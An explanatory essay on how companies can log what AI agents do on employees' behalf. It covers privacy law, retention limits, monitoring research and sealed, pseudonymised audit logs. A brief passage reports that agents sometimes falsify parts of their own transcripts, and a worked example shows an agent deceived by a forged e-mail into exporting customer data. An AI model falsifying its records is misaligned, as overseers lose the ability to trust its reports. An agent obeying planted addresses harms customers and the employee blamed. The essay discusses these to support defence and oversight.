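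A log can also protect somebody who is wrongly accused, which matters more when an AI agent works under an employee's name. If the agent sends the customer file to a forged address, it does so from the sales manager's account. The log would show that she asked for an upload to her mailing firm and that the agent took the address from an e-mail. Without those entries, she might be unable to prove that she didn't choose the address herself.

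That protection depends on an accurate record that the accused person can see. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that agents sometimes falsify parts of their transcripts. A log that only the employer's investigators can quote from provides evidence for the employer but very little for the employee. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the news agency AP that many employers use monitoring tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them, though others track and score people without telling them.

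Most of these benefits require recording only a few things: payments, exports, access to patients' files, and location after an accident. Monitoring for productivity requires the most recording, because an employer could count almost anything as a sign of effort, yet it has the weakest evidence of benefit. It is therefore hard to justify broad monitoring with the benefits of narrow monitoring.

### Privacy can suffer without stress

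Employees who don't know they are being monitored can't be stressed by it, but they still lose control over who knows what about them. Privacy therefore needs to be considered separately from stress, even when every survey shows that staff are content.

In studies that measured it, feeling that one's privacy had been invaded was more strongly linked to monitoring than stress was. In the 2020 analysis, its correlation with monitoring was 0.34, though this estimate comes from four samples and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Monitoring employees can also reduce other people's privacy. The AP report describes college administrators who read a teacher's comments on her students' personal essays, which exposed work the students had written for her.

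The data may also leave the company. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nine widely used monitoring programs. According to Northeastern University, they included Time Doctor 2, Hubstaff, When I Work and Deputy. The researchers signed up as an employer, set up each program, then logged in as a worker and captured the data it sent out (Fortune, 2026).

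All nine programs passed identifying details, such as names, e-mail addresses and company names, directly to outside firms. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising firm AppLovin. Managers were affected in 76 of these, more often than other workers. The programs also sent information about online activity, such as device details, IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains. Each program contacted between 14 and 54 of them.

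An employer would have had trouble learning from the companies' public documents which outsiders received the data. Only two of the nine companies named any outside recipients, and both lists left out some that the researchers observed. Three of the programs could also collect a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background and potentially after the worker had clocked out.

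The published findings concern identifiers, such as names, and web activity, rather than material such as screenshots of someone's e-mail. The 145 domains may belong to fewer than 145 companies, since one company can own several. techyes' *Bossware employer surveillance* (2026), which appears to copy another outlet's report, quotes a Time Doctor spokesperson who denied that the company shares activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertisers or data brokers. She said it uses standard marketing tools and that the outside firms in the study are documented. Kaplan and colleagues don't show what the recipients did with the data, but they argue that an e-mail address is enough to link a worker to profiles that data brokers already hold.

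A company may install such a program to keep confidential data from leaking. But the program regularly sends data about staff to outside services, so under the trigger rules described earlier, it should also be on the auditor's list. Before buying one, a security team could repeat the researchers' test by creating a fictitious employee and watching the network traffic for an afternoon.

Employers can also find new uses for recordings within the company. In 2026, Meta collected employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. An employee might accept logging that helps catch data thieves but object to having her work used to train software that may later do part of it, an objection that surveys of stress would not measure.

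Training an agent also gives an employer a reason to record more people in more detail and to keep the recordings longer, even if the exports would have been enough for its security team. A security team looks for a few suspicious actions and can throw away most of the rest, but a team training an agent needs thousands of examples of ordinary work, such as how people fill in a form or move between windows.

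### What a security audit might cost

Nearly all of this research is about performance monitoring, usually of people whose employer measures them all day. Their experience is very different from that of employees under a security audit that covers a few exports a day. According to Siegel and colleagues, most of the studies took place in call centres or laboratories, many used undergraduates or clerical workers, and half date from 2009 or earlier.

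The categories that Ravid and colleagues use don't fit well either. They count monitoring to protect the organisation from harm as safety monitoring, but group monitoring to prevent losses with performance appraisal. A review of data exports could go in either group, and attitudes were better in the first and worse in the second. In the safety and administrative group, monitoring had a correlation of 0.16 with stress, based on four samples with 538 people. The interval in their table runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so the effect could be zero, although they describe the link with stress as reliable for every purpose.

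The burden of an audit also falls unevenly. If reviewers at a company with 2,000 employees opened ten log entries each working day, they would open about 2,500 a year. If four-fifths of those came from the 50 people who handle most exports, each of the 50 would have about 40 entries reviewed a year, while other employees would each have one reviewed about every four years. A survey of the whole workforce could find almost no stress even if the 50 felt under constant suspicion, so the company should survey them separately.

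Employees may not feel free to do their work even when they are rarely reviewed, though. Some Norwegian hospital staff avoided records they needed because access was logged, even though hospitals barely audited the logs at the time.

The 2020 analysis of breadth, the number of different ways an employer monitors someone, comes closest to comparing targeted and blanket monitoring. Greater breadth was associated with lower autonomy, with a correlation of −0.24 (−0.32 to −0.17) across three samples with 1,204 people. The correlation with stress was 0.17, but the interval from −0.20 to 0.54 is too wide to show whether stress rises or falls with breadth. None of the studies discussed here assigned some staff to a risk-based audit and others to full surveillance.

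A company could run that comparison itself. It would record the same actions in both groups, but review only flagged exports and permission changes in one group and everything in the other, and tell each group how its actions are reviewed. It would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in stress as large as the average in Siegel and colleagues' analysis. It would need more if it assigned whole teams instead of individuals.

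## How much may be logged when an agent acts for an employee?

An employer that reviews only exports and permission changes may still hold a detailed record of its employees' days in the traces of their AI agents. The sales manager's first and last instructions each day show roughly when she starts and stops work. Her questions show what she finds difficult, and her repeated attempts show how long she took to get a task right. At 12 instructions a day, the traces would contain about 1,500 instructions after six months.

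Some of an employee's requests to an agent would reveal mistakes that she never told her boss about. For example, she might ask it to write an apology to a customer whose contract she forgot to renew. Other requests might have little to do with her job, like shortening an email to her physiotherapist. A keystroke log captures much of the same text, but people also explain themselves to an agent, so the agent's trace contains their reasons as well.

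The trace also contains information about people who never used the agent. The eleven old e-mails came from customers and colleagues, and one colleague may have mentioned an illness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the trace is the manager's personal data, and the e-mails are also the personal data of the people who wrote them. Information about health or trade union membership has extra protection, and a company that logs whole prompts will collect some of it unintentionally.

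### How watching the agent becomes watching the employee

If a company logs its agents in full, it also records the work that employees delegate to them, even if its rules forbid monitoring staff. Such a policy sounds reasonable because an agent has no private life, but its effect on employees depends on how much they delegate. When an employee gives an agent one task in ten, the log covers about a tenth of her work, and when she gives it eight in ten, the log covers most of her work under the same rule.

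OpenAI has a good reason to let its monitor read what staff write to their coding agents, because nobody can judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions without knowing those instructions. A manager could use the same messages to rank a team by how many attempts each person needs, and an employer could train agents on them, as Meta did with keystrokes. Employees who realise this may take their awkward questions to a private chatbot account, where the security team can't see them.

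A rule that protected employees would have to treat the parts of a trace differently. Auditors could see the agent's actions, but the user's words and other people's messages would stay restricted until someone had a reason to read them. Whether an employer may restrict access in this way depends partly on what the law requires it to log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based mostly on what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants or judging creditworthiness. This category is unrelated to the high-risk actions in a security team's trigger rules. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks. They also have to let the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, follow its performance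 after release, and let the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, monitor how it operates.

Article 19 requires providers to keep those of these logs that are under their control, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a company rents a recruitment agent that runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may hold most of the log and the company only a small part.

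These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

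An agent that prepares mailing lists probably isn't high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers, so a model that reads agent traces and scores employees could be high-risk even when the agents aren't. The employer would then have to keep that model's logs and tell employees and their representatives before using it.

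Article 12 doesn't require anyone to store every prompt. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems, and otherwise requires logs of events relevant to the purposes above. However, on one reading of the Act, a company that writes prompts into the same automatic log may have to keep them for six months too. The company can avoid this question by storing prompts separately from the event log.

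### When is monitoring necessary and proportionate?

The GDPR already limits what employers may log. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees who depend on them for a salary can't easily refuse. Private employers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They must have a genuine interest, such as preventing leaks, and must need the data for it, meaning no less intrusive method would work as well. Even then, the employee's rights may outweigh that interest. Employers must also collect only what the purpose requires and delete the data when they no longer need it.

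A company can easily show that it needs to log the destination of a customer export and the number of records in it. It would struggle to show that it needs to keep six months of every employee's prompts in readable form, because an investigator could do nearly as well with prompts that stayed locked until an alert.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar reasoning under the right to private life. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a sales engineer opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week, printed some 45 pages of them, and dismissed him. The pages included messages to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life. The Court found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not established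 whether he knew in advance that the company might read the content of his messages, or what specific reason it had for doing so.

The judges based their decision on the scope of the monitoring, the lack of notice and the lack of a specific reason for it. They distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading them, and expected courts to consider how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results. Banning private use of its agents therefore doesn't give an employer the right to read every prompt.

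In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the Court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket mainly because the manager had good grounds to suspect serious, organised theft. He had found losses of more than €80,000 over five months. He told staff about new cameras at the entrances but not about the ones hidden at the checkouts, which filmed several employees stealing or helping others to steal. The Court found no violation, by fourteen votes to three. It also took into account that the filming lasted only ten days and covered an area open to the public, and that few people saw the footage. The judges warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify hidden cameras.

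By the same reasoning, a series of exports to an unknown server might justify opening one team's traces for a week, but it would not justify opening everyone's for a year to see what turned up.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar approach in *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers* (2023). The guidance restricts ordinary monitoring mainly by scope, so the employer must have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means, and tell workers what it collects and why. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and requires senior approval and a time limit. The regulator put the guidance under review after Parliament changed UK data law in 2025, but monitoring must still be necessary and proportionate.

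### Amazon's 31 days and Italy's 21

An employer can lawfully keep a log without suspecting anyone, but even a narrow log can become unlawful if it is kept too long. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses, for example, carry scanners that record each item they handle, and the company used the data to measure each person's work. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon €32 million. In *Employee monitoring*, the CNIL accepts that the demands of the business could justify the scanners, but it objected to how exhaustive and permanent the tracking was, and considered it disproportionate to keep all the data and the resulting statistics.

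Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes the three measures in dispute. One flagged items that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds apart, a possible sign of a mistake. Another recorded when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes, and a third covered the time just before and after breaks. The court allowed all three. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026), it found that they did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy.

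Amazon lost on retention. It had kept all its quality and productivity measures for 31 days, for purposes that ranged from planning shifts to evaluating staff, without showing why it needed each one for that long. The GDPR places the burden of proof on the employer. The ruling doesn't make 31 days too long for every log, and retention accounts for only part of the €15 million fine, which also covers other breaches that Amazon had not contested, including poor security for its video surveillance software. A company that sets a single retention period for a whole agent trace would still make much the same mistake, because it may need the record of a file's destination for months but the wording of a prompt for only a few days.

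Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has set a guideline for how many days employers may keep e-mail metadata, the records that a mail server creates automatically, such as the sender, recipient, time and size of each message. In December 2023 the Garante told employers to keep these records for no more than seven days, or nine if they could show a need. After a public consultation, it raised the guideline to 21 days in June 2024. An employer may keep the records longer if it can prove a specific technical or organisational need. But if longer storage would let the employer monitor staff remotely, Italian labour law requires an agreement with the unions or permission from the labour inspectorate.

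How long an employer keeps records is therefore the deciding factor in Italy too, even when the records contain no message content. In 2025 the Garante fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000, partly for keeping e-mail metadata for 90 days and browsing logs for a year.

A company with a high-risk agent in Italy will eventually have to keep one log for at least six months, while a guideline limits another to 21 days. It can meet both by storing the two logs separately.

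### Notice laws in the United States

American employers have much more freedom. Federal law mostly allows a company to monitor its own systems. Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* describes the laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware as requiring only notice to employees. Connecticut waives the notice when an employer has reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

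Maine now also restricts the scope of monitoring. According to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*, the law took effect on 29 July 2026 and covers monitoring through computers, telephones and similar systems, but exempts security cameras and GPS tracking of company vehicles. *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law* (Cardman, 2026) lists the main duties. Employers must notify staff before monitoring starts and again in writing every year, and must tell applicants at interview. They may not use audio or video monitoring in an employee's home or car unless the job requires it. A Maine company that uses agent traces to monitor staff should assume that the law applies and mention the traces in its notice.

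California adopted two narrower laws on 30 September 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature cut the first back considerably before passing it. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) reproduces, would have protected employee-only areas and off-duty hours. The final text bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms and lets employees leave tracking devices outside, with some exceptions. A broader proposal, CalMatters' *AB 1221* (2025), failed in committee in February 2026.

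The other law, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), could affect agent audits because it bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state or collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' communications or behaviour other than through direct observation by a person. Using a model to read an employee's prompts and label her disgruntled, in order to predict a leak, would probably break this law, but using one to flag an upload to an unlisted server would not.

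The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. But the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only biometric data, such as a face or voice, so California's law may apply to written prompts that the EU ban does not cover.

Under both of the new California laws, whether logging is legal depends on its scope, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. Neither law limits how long an employer may keep a log. But the state's general privacy law, which has covered employees of larger companies since 2023, forbids keeping personal information for longer than the company's stated purpose reasonably requires.

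### Recording much and showing little

A company can keep a trace detailed enough for an investigation and still hide most of it from its own staff. Giving each agent its own account helps. If an export agent opens 300 files at three in the morning, the log then attributes this to the agent acting on a manager's behalf, rather than to the manager. But the company still has to record whom the agent worked for, because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a log that shows only who made the last call doesn't show who started the task. A separate account also hides little if the agent works for only one person.

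The log can replace the user's name with a pseudonym. For fixed identifiers, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests keyed hashes, and the same method works for employee numbers. A hash function H turns a number into a string of characters that nobody can turn back directly. With 2,000 employees, though, anyone could hash all 2,000 numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash adds a secret to the calculation, so that only someone with the key can make the comparison:

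pseudonym = H(key, employee number, month).

Because the month is part of the input, the manager gets a new pseudonym every month, and an auditor can't build up a long profile of her. But this also makes a leak that runs from March to June look like the work of four people, unless software with access to the key links the pseudonyms. If only one person in a team of twelve sends lists to mailing firms, an auditor can identify her without the key. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal data for a company that holds the key.

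Prompts and e-mails need stronger protection because their content identifies people. The system can encrypt them as it writes the log and keep them encrypted until an alert. It has to extract some facts before encrypting them, such as the source of an address, or no rule will raise an alert about a forged e-mail. Encrypting this content is safer than deleting it because an investigator can still recover a field that turns out to matter.

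It's hard to decide what to seal. An auditor needs an action's full arguments as evidence, but when an agent sends an e-mail, the text of the message is one of the arguments. The system would have to split them, leaving the recipient visible and sealing the message. Even a file name, such as "redundancies, final", can reveal too much. Sealing also doesn't prevent software from reading the text before it is encrypted. If a model reviews every prompt at that stage, the company is still monitoring every prompt, and a careless summary by the model could put the contents back into the open log.

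To keep one curious person from opening the seal, the company can split the decryption key K. The system draws a random string R of the same length and gives it to the security team. It combines K with R, bit by bit, and gives the result to a privacy officer or a staff representative:

K = R ⊕ (K ⊕ R).

Here ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Either part alone looks random, but combining them produces K.

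Two-person release works only if alerts are fairly rare. If the hypothetical company had 2,000 employees and opened the text after each of the Purdue system's 597 daily flags, the average employee would have a run unsealed about every third working day. At five minutes per request, each of the two people would need about 50 hours a day to consider every request, so in practice they would approve everything. A higher false-positive rate therefore also means less privacy for employees. The company could require a reviewer to look at the open part of the entry first and ask for the text only if that doesn't settle the matter.

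Someone who wants to read the manager's prompts could also write an alert rule that the manager's ordinary work will trigger. The second person should therefore see the rule behind each alert and when it last changed.

Short retention protects employees even if the other safeguards fail, because nobody can misuse text that no longer exists. The company might keep sealed text for 21 days and the open record of actions for six months. Deleting part of a hash-chained log would normally break the chain, but the system can chain a fingerprint of the encrypted text and later destroy only the decryption key. This makes the text unreadable, even in backups, and the chain can still be verified. Destroying the key does not affect copies an investigator has already made.

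Deleting text after three weeks means losing evidence. If a fault causes one harmful run a day and a 1 percent random sample takes 125 days to reveal it, the company will have the text of only the last 21 harmful runs. The problem is harder to manage when agents have a persistent memory, meaning notes that they carry from one run to the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping the parts of a session that contributed to the memory for as long as the memory lasts. Otherwise an agent might trust a server for a year because of an e-mail that the company deleted after three weeks. The company can either delete such memories along with their sources or keep some text for longer.

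Finally, the company can log every search and release, including who asked and why. Such a log deters misuse only if somebody reads it, and the Norwegian hospitals show that logs can easily go unread. The company could also let employees see who has opened records about them, after a delay so that the notice doesn't warn a suspect during an investigation. But an administrator with direct access to the storage may leave no entry in the log. The design in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explicitly doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store. If one department controls the log, the record of who reads it and both halves of the key, employees depend on that department's good behaviour, whatever the software does.

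### One export, before and after an alert

This invented entry for the sales manager's customer list shows how these safeguards would work together. The middle column is what an auditor sees during routine review. The last column is what an investigator sees after an alert, once two people have agreed to release part of the run.

| Field | Before an alert | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday afternoon | Tuesday, 14:09:32 |
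| Agent | Export agent 12 | Export agent 12 |
| User | U-7F3A | The sales manager's name |
| Instruction | Sealed | "Send the lapsed customers to our mailing firm" |
| Data sent | 4,000 customer names and addresses | The same description, with the file itself still sealed |
| Destination | Full server address, not on the trusted list | The same address |
| Source of the address | An e-mail from outside the company | The text and sender of that e-mail |
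| Other e-mails the agent read | Ten, sealed | Ten, still sealed |
| Approval | None | None |
| Policy decision | Allowed under export rule, version 3 | The same decision |
| Releases | None | Who asked, who agreed, the time and the reason |

Software still uses the exact time to check the order of events, but a human auditor doesn't need it for routine review. Hiding it from the auditor makes the manager's working hours harder to reconstruct.

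The open fields explain the alert. An agent has sent 4,000 customer records to an unlisted server whose address it found in an e-mail from outside. The fields don't show whether the manager meant to use that server. The investigator asks for the instruction, the manager's name and that one e-mail, and the privacy officer agrees. The e-mail comes from a domain that differs from the mailing firm's by one letter. The investigator can now have the address blocked and tell the manager that she did nothing wrong, without having read the colleague's message about his illness.

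Releasing so little could also mislead the investigator. If the attacker had prepared the fraud with an earlier, friendlier message, that message would be among the ten sealed e-mails, and she might not think to ask for it. If he had first persuaded someone to add his server to the trusted list, the entry would look much less alarming and trigger no alert. The text would become unreadable after 21 days, so a company that discovered the theft in the second month would know where its customers' addresses had gone but not who had asked for them.
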